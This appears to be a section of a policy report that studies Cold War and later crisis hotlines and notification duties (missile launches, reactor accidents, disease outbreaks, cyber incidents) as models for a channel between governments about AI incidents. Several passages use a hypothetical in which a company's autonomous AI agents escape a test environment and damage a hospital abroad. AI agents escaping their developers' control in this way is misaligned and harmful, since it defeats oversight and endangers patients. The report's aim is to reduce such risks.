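Within hours of the attack on the Liberty, Israel told the American naval attaché in Tel Aviv that its forces had hit the ship in error, and apologised. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Israel's ambassador that the speed of this notice might in itself have avoided very serious consequences, but that he found it amazing that a torpedo-boat commander could fail to recognise an American naval vessel. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* records that two days later another department official told the ambassador that Washington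 could find "no satisfactory explanation". American officials believed at once that Israel had done it, since Israel had no reason to invent that. They were much slower to believe that it was a mistake, even though Israel was a friendly government and had apologised quickly. A rival claiming to have hit a hospital by mistake would have even more trouble being believed.

The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, when Israeli forces were advancing in Syria and Kosygin wrote that unless they stopped within hours, Moscow would take the necessary actions, "including military". The message left Moscow at 8:48 a.m., Washington time, and Johnson had a translation at 9:05. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military".

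Johnson's advisers discussed whether Moscow was testing them and whether a polite reply would look like backing down. Johnson replied at 9:39, calmly and without a threat, that Israel had assured him it would stop and now believed the firing had ended. Kosygin answered five minutes later that his contacts in Damascus reported a continuing offensive. Most people in the White House thought he was probably right, and Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, tried to reach friendly embassies in Damascus to find out. Meanwhile, Johnson approved an order turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the move to Moscow at once.

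The argument ended when televised UN proceedings showed that Israel had accepted the ceasefire arrangements of the UN's General Bull. Neither leader had persuaded the other by teletype. Simon and Simon credit the level-headed American reaction for the outcome, but the fleet's turn and the end of the Israeli advance are also plausible explanations. All three happened within about three hours.

The speed of the line also caused problems. On 6 June Kosygin left a message from Johnson unanswered for more than eight hours, during which his ambassador in New York agreed to a resolution that, as Thompson put it in the State Department's *183. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Kosygin "now wanted to get away from". On 10 June Moscow sent a KGB officer to sound out an American diplomat over lunch about how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the leaders had settled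 the matter by the time lunch ended. A fast line can push leaders to decide before information arrives from slower sources.

### Afghanistan, 1979

In December 1979 Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan and killed its leader, Hafizullah Amin, in the presidential palace, according to the State Department's history of the period. On 27 December Moscow told the American ambassador that it had sent troops at the Afghan leadership's request. President Carter rejected this explanation in a message to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, pointing out that the same troops had overthrown the government that had supposedly invited them (text in Alpha History). UPI (1979) reported that Carter used the hotline on Friday 28 December and received a reply early on Saturday.

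The Wilson Center's *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting* (1979) contains Brezhnev's reply to Carter, which the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, approved before it was sent. Brezhnev repeated that the Afghan government had asked for troops many times over almost two years, most recently on 26 December, and added that Moscow and the Afghan side both knew this. Carter had no way to check, because the Afghan leader, Amin, was dead and his successor owed his position to the Soviet army.

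Brezhnev's hotline message to Carter about the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan was misleading but partly true. The Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops several times in 1979, but Soviet forces then killed its leader, Amin. Brezhnev used the requests to support a false claim about the troops' purpose. The coding tapes and the teletype worked perfectly, so Carter could be sure that he was reading Brezhnev's words, but he disbelieved them because of what Soviet forces had visibly done in Kabul.

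Carter told the American public in January that the Soviet claim was false. He had already asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, and recalled his ambassador, according to HISTORY.com's *U.S.-Russia detente ends* (2010). Brezhnev had also promised to withdraw the troops once the reasons for the Afghan request no longer existed, but they did not leave until nine years later.

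The exchange fits Sobel's account of cheap talk, since Moscow would have claimed an invitation whether or not it had a genuine one. The hotline was still useful to Carter because it let him threaten Brezhnev directly and get an answer within a day, but that answer gave him no reason to change his mind about the facts.

### Calls that nobody takes

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, with 24 people on board. American officials tried for some twelve hours to reach anyone senior in Beijing. China then blamed the EP-3 for turning into the fighter, Washington blamed the fighter's pilot for flying too close, and the two governments never agreed on the cause. China released the crew after 11 days, when the American ambassador delivered a letter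 saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing.

China's leaders may have been silent only because their account of the incident came from the navy whose pilot had died, and they had to settle on a position before anyone could speak for them. But American officials couldn't tell this from an unanswered call, since a government preparing to hold the crew as a bargaining chip would have been just as silent.

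In 2008 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link. It improved the communications equipment but did not change the politics between the two countries. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained that the few times Washington had tried a hotline to Beijing, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

The balloon incident of 2023 came closer to the kind of warning an AI channel would carry, because China claimed it was an accident. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early February, China's foreign ministry publicly described it as a civilian airship for weather research that winds had blown off course. The United States called it a surveillance balloon, shot it down on 4 February and immediately proposed a call between the two defence ministers. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the use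 of force had not created a proper atmosphere for talking.

American officials later acknowledged that the wind might well have carried the balloon off its planned route, and the Pentagon assessed that it had not collected intelligence over the United States. China's claim that the balloon had strayed by accident may therefore have been partly true, even though it was a spy balloon. But to make the accident believable, Beijing would have had to disclose the planned route, which would have revealed the balloon's purpose. An intelligence service that lost control of an AI agent would likewise have to choose between revealing what the agent was for and giving an account that its rival had little reason to believe.

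China does sometimes answer crisis calls. In late October 2020, rumours spread that Donald Trump was planning to attack islands that China claims in the South China Sea. South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* called the rumours unfounded and reported that a new working group of the two militaries on crisis communication had just met. On 30 October General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned his Chinese counterpart. He told the Senate a year later that he had called to say the United States was not going to attack. No attack followed, but that doesn't show whether the Chinese general believed him.

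North Korea has deliberately stopped answering its hotlines more regularly than any other state. The two Koreas opened their first direct telephone line in 1971, and officials have long made routine calls at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. North Korea cut the lines in June 2020, officially over leaflets that South Korean activists were sending across the border, and a week later blew up the building that had housed the two sides' joint liaison office. It restored the lines in July 2021 but stopped answering two weeks later, when the United States and South Korea began a military exercise. It resumed answering in October 2021 and stopped again in April 2023.

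These cuts sent a clear message because the calls were routine. When the South rang at nine and got no answer, it knew within minutes that something had changed, and the North usually announced its reasons. Cutting the lines was also easy for the North, which could restore them in a day, but it did harm people. When North Korean soldiers found a South Korean fisheries official in their waters in September 2020 and shot him, the South had no working military line on which to ask for his return. A few days later, President Moon called for the line to be restored.

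A government that refuses calls in protest would do so after either an accident or an attack, so its silence is weak evidence about the incident, much like the silence of a government that knows nothing. When Beijing refused Washington's call after the 2023 balloon incident, Washington learned that Beijing was angry but nothing new about the balloon. By contrast, the American and Soviet governments kept their link open through the Afghan crisis and used it to argue with each other.

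### Does a hotline encourage risk?

Besides wishing to protest, Chinese officials have been reluctant because they suspect that a crisis line makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, and so encourages them to do it more. The line is often compared to a seat belt that tempts a driver to speed. At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, the defence minister Li Shangfu argued that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) reports that the Chinese military repeated its opposition to "close-in reconnaissance" alongside an account of friendly maritime talks.

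A hotline could in principle make clashes more likely by encouraging more patrols. Suppose American patrols lead to ten dangerous encounters a year, each with a 2% chance of becoming a clash without a hotline and a 1% chance with one. The hotline would then cut the expected rate from one clash in five years to one in ten. If the added safety led Washington to double its patrols, and encounters doubled with them, the rate would return to one in five years. Any larger increase would leave both sides worse off than they were without the hotline.

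The United States replies that its patrols are lawful and will continue with or without a hotline, so refusing to talk removes only the protection a hotline offers. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, told the same Singapore conference that dialogue was "not a reward" but a necessity. His department also blamed Chinese pilots for the danger. In October 2023 it counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

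American patrols continued while China suspended military contacts in 2022 and 2023, which suggests that they don't depend much on having a hotline. But a rough count of patrols can't show whether commanders take more risks when they know they can explain themselves afterwards. Better data wouldn't end the disagreement either, because Washington wants to patrol without accidents, while Beijing wants fewer patrols. American fear of an accident is useful to Beijing, and a hotline would reduce it.

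A similar suspicion could arise about AI. If a government can explain away a company's escaped agents in a call, it has less reason to restrain the company, and a rival might prefer to leave that government worried. As with patrols, whether that concern outweighs the benefit of a warning depends on how much behaviour would change.

### US-Chinese military channels in 2026

China suspended its military channels with Washington in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore them in November 2023, but contacts remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence chiefs agreed in Malaysia in October 2025 to establish military channels. In August 2026, the American commander for the Pacific and the Chinese commander responsible for the area around Taiwan held talks in Canada, the first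 such meeting in two years.

After the Washington summit of September 2026, which also produced the agreement on an AI channel, China's foreign ministry announced that the Chinese and US militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found the one-page Chinese statement light on details. Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* pointed out that the American statements after the summit did not mention the new mechanism.

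The crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon reported that the two delegations had discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly, but gave no details of any specific agreement. Press reports called this the group's first meeting, while China's defence ministry, quoted by Global Times, called it the fourth. A group with almost the same name had met in October 2020, so the two counts probably start from different dates. The two militaries have repeatedly set up the same arrangements over the years.

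The maritime safety talks, which date from a 1998 agreement, have lasted longer. The US and Chinese militaries met under that agreement in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, as Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reported. Godek and Elmgren take these meetings as a model for AI. The meetings give each side practice in comparing its account of an incident with the other's.

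China's public position on crisis hotlines has become slightly more favorable. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms between China, Russia and the United States. Beijing closed its lines during the last dispute over Taiwan, so the test of this shift will be whether it keeps them open during the next one.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Message | Time to reply | Believed? | What followed |
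|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, October 1962, before the hotline | Offer to withdraw missiles | Next day, after an 11-hour transmission | Accepted, then checked from the air | Soviet withdrawal |
| USS Liberty, 8 June 1967 | American planes are only investigating | 63 minutes | Apparently | Moscow informed Egypt |
| Syria, 10 June 1967 | Soviet threat to act | 51 minutes | Taken seriously | US fleet turned east; ceasefire |
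| Afghanistan, December 1979 | Kabul invited Soviet troops (in reply to Carter) | Within a day | No | SALT II postponed; sanctions |
| EP-3, April 2001 | American calls about crew and aircraft | About 12 hours | Each side rejected the other's account | Crew freed after 11 days |
| Balloon, February 2023 | American request for a call | China declined | No message to judge | Channels restored in November |
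| Korea, June 2020 | Routine daily calls | 13 months | The cut itself was understood as a protest | Lines restored, then cut again |

The table's seven rows are too few to establish how often warnings succeed. In the two cases where a leader's factual claim clearly met its test, over Cuba and the carriers in 1967, the receiver could check it himself. Brezhnev's claim failed because Carter could see events that contradicted it. This pattern agrees with the models, but it might be weaker in a different selection of crises.

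The records are also one-sided. Simon and Simon warn that Soviet papers may be missing or unreliable, since leaders sometimes wrote them with the future in mind. Evidence of what officials in Moscow believed in 1967 therefore comes largely from Americans such as Thompson, who gave his recollections from a hospital bed more than a year later. Reports of unanswered calls come mostly from the side that called. Governments have little reason to publicise a call that prevented trouble, so successes may be missing from the list.

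We can't rerun a crisis without its hotline to see what difference the hotline made, but the Liberty incident offers a partial comparison because Washington sent the same warning through two channels. An American official telephoned the Soviet embassy at 10:15 a.m., an hour before Johnson's message went out on the hotline. According to Simon and Simon, Kosygin first learned of the attack from the hotline, so that message reached him sooner than the embassy's report. We don't know how he would have reacted if the embassy's report had arrived first, perhaps after his own navy's report of American planes heading for Egypt.

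## Case histories of duties to report accidents and launches

Unlike a hotline, a notification duty obliges a government to notify others, at least on paper. Rival states have accepted such duties for nuclear accidents, missile tests and disease outbreaks, and some have accepted weaker arrangements for cyber incidents. Governments have generally announced planned events much more reliably than they have reported accidents.

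### Missile launches and the centers that announce them

Washington and Moscow signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in September 1971. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the arms talks of the time, in which the American side proposed the notifications. Each government must immediately report any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. It must also immediately report unexplained objects on its missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. Each must announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory towards the other country. The two governments send urgent messages over the leaders' hotline.

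The accident clauses apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the government that had the accident decides whether it could. The agreement doesn't list what a report must contain or give the other side a way to check it. Little is public about how either government has used these clauses. The launch clause was clearer, but it didn't require notice of a Soviet missile fired across Siberia at a test range in Kamchatka.

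In May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* requires the launching government to give the planned date, launch area and area of impact at least 24 hours ahead. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), negotiators working on a larger treaty had already drafted very similar language on launch notices, so Washington proposed signing that part separately.

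The notice contains enough to explain a launch and not much more. For a missile fired from a submarine, the launching side can name just a sea or a quarter of an ocean, so the notice doesn't reveal the submarine's position. The launching side also decides how large to draw the impact area. A notice stays valid for four days, and within that time the launching side doesn't have to report a delay or cancellation, so its engineers don't have to explain a fault to a rival.

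A state that receives a launch notice can use its satellites and radars to check within minutes whether the missile is following the announced path. This check matters because a government planning an attack could announce a test as cover. The same sensors can also detect unannounced launches. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of the notices since 1988, though most information about compliance is confidential.

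The notices pass between two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the governments agreed in September 1987 to set up. The American center belongs to the State Department and the Russian one to the defence ministry. The founding agreement, reproduced in Friedersdorf's *Letter dated 8 March 1988 addressed to the President of the Conference* (1988), requires yearly meetings and keeps messages confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. Launch notices are the only messages the centers must carry under it, but either government may send others "at its own discretion as a display of good will".

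*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes an American staff that maintains the line around the clock and tests it with human contact every two hours. Between 2017 and 2022, the American center exchanged almost 12,900 notices with Russia under New START, the treaty that then limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces. This gave operators constant practice, and because the two countries had agreed on formats, operators could send most messages without asking a superior first.

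On 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks. The Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down, and Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent an unusual message through the center that day, telling Russia about the alert and adding that it was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov count this as a success. The message got through, but the case is weak evidence about credibility, because the attacks were on television and made the reason for the alert obvious.

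### Launch notices in 2026

The 1988 agreement has outlasted several related treaties. Russia stopped implementing New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. When Russia tested its Sarmat intercontinental missile that May, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed that Moscow had notified the United States and other countries (Vedomosti, *Песков*, 2026). The next day he told journalists that a special notification system covers all such launches (Teslova, *Kremlin hails Sarmat missile test as 'important event' for Russian security*, 2026). Russian officials have also reiterated their commitment to launch notices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

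Russia notified Washington in November 2024 before it attacked the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with an Oreshnik missile. The notice gave American officers an explanation for the launch before they detected it.

China has no missile launch notification agreement with the United States. It has had one with Russia since 2009, which the Russian parliament extended to 2030, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *ballistic missile launch notification agreement entered into force*. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine test-fired a missile into the Pacific. China's navy said it had notified relevant countries in advance, as Global Times' *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026) reported. An American official complained that China gave only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to The Straits Times' *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile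 test*. Both statements can be true, because the two countries have never agreed on how much notice China must give or which details it must include.

Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons for China's reluctance. American intelligence would learn from a notice when to watch. Regular notices would also draw attention to how often China tests; in 2021 it tested more than the rest of the world combined. And Beijing suspects that safer relations encourage American risk-taking, the same objection it raises to crisis hotlines. China does routinely warn pilots and sailors to stay out of an area before a test, but without saying what the danger is.

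The United States proposed launch notices among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but the State Department reported in May 2026 that the proposal had no consensus. The United States and 40 other states have also called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches, including the rocket's general class, launch window, launch area and direction, according to *USA and 40 other states urge advance warning of intercontinental missile launches*. Russia's foreign ministry criticised the appeal in August, as RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reported, although Russia is already obliged to give the United States much the same notice for its missiles.

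### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry beforehand, following an established procedure. For reasons Gottemoeller and Zhukov say are still unknown, the notice never reached the defence ministry, and the crews of Russia's early-warning system didn't know a launch was coming.

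The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was larger than those Norway usually fired, and Russian officers mistook it for an American missile launched from a submarine. A lone missile was unlikely to be an all-out attack, but a single warhead exploding high over Russia might have blinded its radars before a bigger strike. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert, and he and his commanders spent several minutes considering what to do. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Analysts still disagree about how close Russia came to deciding to fire.

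Norway had followed its procedure, but the procedure ended at the foreign ministry and did not ensure that the notice reached a radar station. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice through Russia's risk reduction center would have prevented the scare. That is plausible because the center is inside the defence ministry, though messages can also get lost within a ministry. A stricter procedure could have required the early-warning command itself to acknowledge the notice, and Norway could have delayed the launch until it did.

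The scare strengthened interest in a far more ambitious arrangement. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work side by side and exchange early-warning data on launches by their own and other countries. The center never opened because the governments quarrelled over funding, liability and taxes, and then over American missile defences. In 2008 Russia also stopped sending notices under the Hague Code of Conduct, a looser arrangement among more than 140 states, complaining that the United States was not complying. The short agreement of 1988 continued to work. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest and clearly defined duties last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail.

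### The Indian missile, 2022

Since 2005, an agreement has required India and Pakistan to give each other at least 72 hours' notice before a five-day window in which they will test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. The foreign ministries exchange the notices through their embassies, and no missile tested may cross the border or land within 75 km of it. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, which fly under power like small aircraft.

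On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile, which flew more than 100 km through Pakistani airspace and crashed near Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. The two armies' directors of operations had shared a hotline for decades, but Alberque and colleagues report that India did not use its hotlines to alert Pakistan.

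Pakistan's military made the incident public on 10 March. India acknowledged the launch the following day, about 48 hours after it happened, called it deeply regrettable and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan asked why India had not told it immediately and demanded a joint investigation. India investigated alone and later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. Some Pakistani leaders still maintain that the launch was a deliberate provocation or a test, according to Alberque and colleagues.

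India's account was probably true, but its timing made it much less useful. By 11 March, Pakistan had already displayed the evidence, and a government that had fired the missile on purpose would also have had to offer an innocent explanation. A call within minutes would have been more informative, because a government that had fired deliberately would have had more reason to wait and see what Pakistan had noticed.

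Neither of the two most relevant agreements clearly obliged India to call Pakistan about the BrahMos missile. The launch agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and a separate 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons. A narrow trigger can exclude a dangerous event even when its wording is clear. A broader trigger could be based on the effect instead of the weapon, for example "any unplanned military object that enters the other state's airspace". This would have covered the BrahMos, but it would also cover many stray drones.

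India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, through several crises, under an agreement not to attack them. They have been less consistent about notifying each other of missile tests. In interviews with Alberque and colleagues, officials on both sides complained of tests that the other should have announced and didn't.

### Chernobyl and the duty to report reactor accidents

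Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Moscow did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km away. The Swedes first suspected their own reactor. Then other Scandinavian stations reported raised readings, and the wind direction suggested that the source was in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow but learned nothing. At 9 p.m. that day, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement a few sentences long acknowledging an accident.

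Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. It applies when an accident has released or is likely to release radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The government concerned must notify the states at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then tell them what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own measurements. Each member names a contact point. The convention sets no deadline in hours and gives the IAEA no right to inspect the site.

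On 3 October 1986, a week after Moscow signed the convention, an explosion and fire crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, in the Atlantic east of Bermuda. This time, Mikhail Gorbachev informed President Reagan within about a day. The convention did not require him to, because it was not yet in force and leaves reports of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. He may have learned from Chernobyl, but he also had little to gain from silence, since the US Navy was likely to notice a burning submarine there.

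But detection by outsiders doesn't always bring an admission. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, and no government reported a release. Scientists used wind data to estimate that it came from the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex called Mayak. Russia denied an accident there. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to endanger health, so even if the scientists were right, Russia could argue that the convention did not apply.

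### Disease outbreaks and WHO's right to ask

Unlike the nuclear convention, the International Health Regulations spell out what happens when the news comes from someone other than the government. They bind almost every state. The current version dates from 2005, when governments revised the older rules after SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that appeared in southern China in November 2002. China reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) only in February 2003, a day after rumours had reached the organisation's Beijing office. The rules then in force required states to report just three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever.

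The revised regulations name four diseases that a state must always report, among them smallpox and SARS. For any other event, officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify WHO of a health event if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes: whether its public health impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions. The government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event, then 24 hours to notify WHO. It sends the notice through a designated national office that must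 be reachable at all times. The notice should include laboratory results, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the measures taken.

WHO can also ask a government to verify unofficial reports, such as a newspaper article or a doctor's post online. The government then has 24 hours to send at least a first reply. If it declines WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO may share the information it has with other states. Governments therefore have less reason to stay silent than under the nuclear convention, because they may still have to answer a direct question.

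The procedure faced its hardest test at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked China for information the next day. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline, and described 44 cases. WHO's request, based on public information, had produced an official answer within days, but it could not get China to disclose everything it knew. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but foreign scientists did not see its genome until 11 January, when a researcher in Shanghai released it without official permission.

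Honest reporting can also hurt the country that reports. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and their government quickly told the world. Within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry protested that the bans punished the country for being good at finding new variants. States are not supposed to impose needless restrictions under the International Health Regulations, but WHO can't enforce this, and a health minister elsewhere may have concluded that it is better to report a little later.

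### Cyber incidents

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three links for cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data on malicious software. A telephone line would connect the White House's cyber coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry questions about incidents of national concern. The arrangement is probably the closest technical precedent for a channel on AI incidents, since a break-in by escaped AI agents would at first look like any other cyberattack. However, each government decides for itself what counts as a "national concern", and the arrangement set no deadline for an answer.

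In October 2016, Obama used a direct line to warn Putin against disrupting the American election through hacking. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists this as a use of the leaders' hotline set up in 1963, while American press reports at the time said a message went over the new cyber link between the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Russia denied any involvement. Three months later, American intelligence agencies published their conclusion that Putin had ordered the interference. The link was meant to clear up misunderstandings, but Washington believed the interference was deliberate, and a denial from the government it suspected could not change its mind.

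The cyber link has seen little use. The figures in Gottemoeller and Zhukov add up to 26 cyber notices between 2017 and 2022, including messages to and from other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a 57-country security body. There were nearly 500 times as many nuclear notices under New START. The same operators handle both kinds of notice, so they know the equipment. But neither government has built up a record of cyber messages that turned out to be true, which the other could use to judge the next one.

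The United Nations opened a worldwide directory of contacts for cyber incidents in May 2024. Participation is voluntary, and more than 100 states have named diplomatic or technical contacts. The UN secretariat regularly sends them a "ping", a test message that they should acknowledge. Pings would reveal outdated contact details, which may be why American calls to Beijing went unanswered. They can't show whether an official who acknowledges a routine test would also respond, or tell the truth, during a crisis.

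A 2021 UN expert report deals with another obstacle, the fear that answering amounts to a confession. It recommends that a state harmed by a cyber operation notify the state from whose territory the operation came. The second state should acknowledge the message, which does not mean accepting its claims. For the hospital case, this suggests that B need not wait for A's warning. B could send A the addresses in its logs and ask for an explanation. A's government might learn from that message that a company on its soil had lost control of its agents.

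### Which features go with compliance

The table sets these duties beside four features that might explain their records. The judgements in the middle columns are rough.

| Duty | Trigger | Routine traffic | Can outsiders detect the event? | Cost of reporting | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russian launch notices, 1988 | Any launch of a listed missile type | Regular | Yes, within minutes | Low | No reported disruption |
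| Indian-Pakistani lists of nuclear facilities, 1988 | Fixed date | Yearly | In part | Low | Every year since 1992 |
| Indian-Pakistani test notices, 2005 | Planned tests of some missiles | Regular | Usually | Low | Complaints of missed notices |
| Reactor accidents, 1986 | Release that matters to another state | Little | Often, within days | High | Ruthenium release unreported |
| Disease outbreaks, 2005 | Four diseases or four questions | Regular | Often, through unofficial reports | High | Slow reply over COVID-19 |
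| US-Russian cyber link, 2013 | "National concern" | Little | The damage, but often not the author | High | Rarely used |

The most reliable duties combine precise triggers, regular messages and little harm to the reporting government, so we can't tell from the table which of these matters most. These duties also cover planned events. A government chooses the day of a missile test and has nothing to apologise for when it announces one. No governments have built a comparable record of reporting accidents, which come at a bad time and usually embarrass someone. India and Pakistan have also missed notices under a test agreement that looks much like the American and Russian one on paper, so similar terms don't guarantee similar compliance.

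Outside detection reduces what a government can expect to gain by keeping quiet. Suppose a government loses 6 units, in compensation and embarrassment, if it reports an accident. If it hides the accident, it loses 10 units if the truth comes out and nothing otherwise. It then does better to report only if it puts the chance of discovery above 60%. If a no-fault rule cut the loss from reporting to 3 units, any chance above 30% would be enough. But even near-certain detection doesn't guarantee a prompt report. In the BrahMos case, India must have expected Pakistan to find the missile and still took two days, perhaps because officials were arguing over what to say.

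States can reliably detect AI incidents only after the damage is done. B will notice when its hospital stops working, but it won't notice agents that have left a company's test environment and not yet broken into anything, which is when a warning would help it most. Gomez and colleagues propose a duty to report every loss of control, which would cover this stage, but A could ignore it with less risk of being caught.

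States could also announce some events in advance, as they do with launch notices. Before a large security test with autonomous agents, A could tell B the dates and the network addresses from which the agents will work. If the agents escaped and turned up in B's hospital, B could compare its logs with the list A had already sent. Regular notices would also give both offices practice. The list wouldn't prove that nobody had sent the agents there on purpose. China's objection to missile notices would apply here too, because a rival would learn when and where to watch. A developer may start such tests many times a day, so the two governments would have to agree on how large a test must be to require notice.

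## Archives and experiments on how governments judge intentions

When A's warning arrives, B's minister already has an opinion of A's government. The formal models reduced that opinion to a starting probability. Declassified documents show how leaders formed such opinions and what changed their minds. Experimenters can vary one part of a message at a time and see how people respond.

### Signals and indices

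In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence about a rival into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or action with an agreed meaning, such as a diplomatic note or the recall of an ambassador. Governments use signals to shape how others see them, and a deceptive government can send the same signals as an honest one. An index is a statement or action that observers believe because it seems directly tied to the rival's capabilities or intentions, and therefore hard to fake.

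During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet military intelligence reported an American order to prepare hospitals for casualties. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) lists this report among the key intelligence that reached Khrushchev just before he wrote his letter of 26 October. Quek treats the order as a costly signal, but for Khrushchev it was also something like an index. He learned of it from his own spies, which probably made it harder to dismiss than a note from Washington announcing the same thing.

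Whether something counts as an index depends on the observer's theory of the rival. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, gives the example of officials who think governments start foreign wars to distract people from trouble at home. These officials would take unrest in a rival state as a sign of coming aggression, while colleagues who reject the theory would not. A rival that learns what its observers look for can also stage it, which makes the index no more reliable than a signal.

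A's message about the escaped agents is a signal. B might believe it more readily if B had also intercepted calls between the company's engineers trying to work out what their agents had done, or if the same agents had damaged hospitals in A. A could stage this evidence, but it would have had to plan the deception before the attack and guess where B would look. Indices can also count against A. If A's intelligence officers had visited the company a week earlier, B's minister would probably give the visit more weight than any denial.

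### What leaders notice and what intelligence services count

Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how governments judge a rival's long-term intentions, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports as well as interviews with former officials. The first is that observers look at the rival's military strength, especially changes in it. The second is that they look at other costly actions, such as invading a weaker state or signing a binding arms treaty. The third, her own, is selective attention, which holds that leaders and intelligence services notice different things. Leaders trust their own theories and vivid information, above all their impressions from meeting the other side. Intelligence services rely on what they have most experience tracking, usually weapons.

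She tested these explanations on American views of the Soviet Union under Carter and in Reagan's second term, and on British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Carter's advisers disagreed about what Soviet actions meant. The Soviet Union intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, and also signed SALT II in June 1979. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, distrusted Moscow early on and took its interventions in Africa as evidence that it wanted to expand. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought Moscow was taking opportunities as they came. Carter moved sharply towards Brzezinski's view only after the invasion of Afghanistan. In a television interview on 31 December 1979, days after Brezhnev's misleading reply on the hotline, Carter said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else Moscow had done during his presidency.

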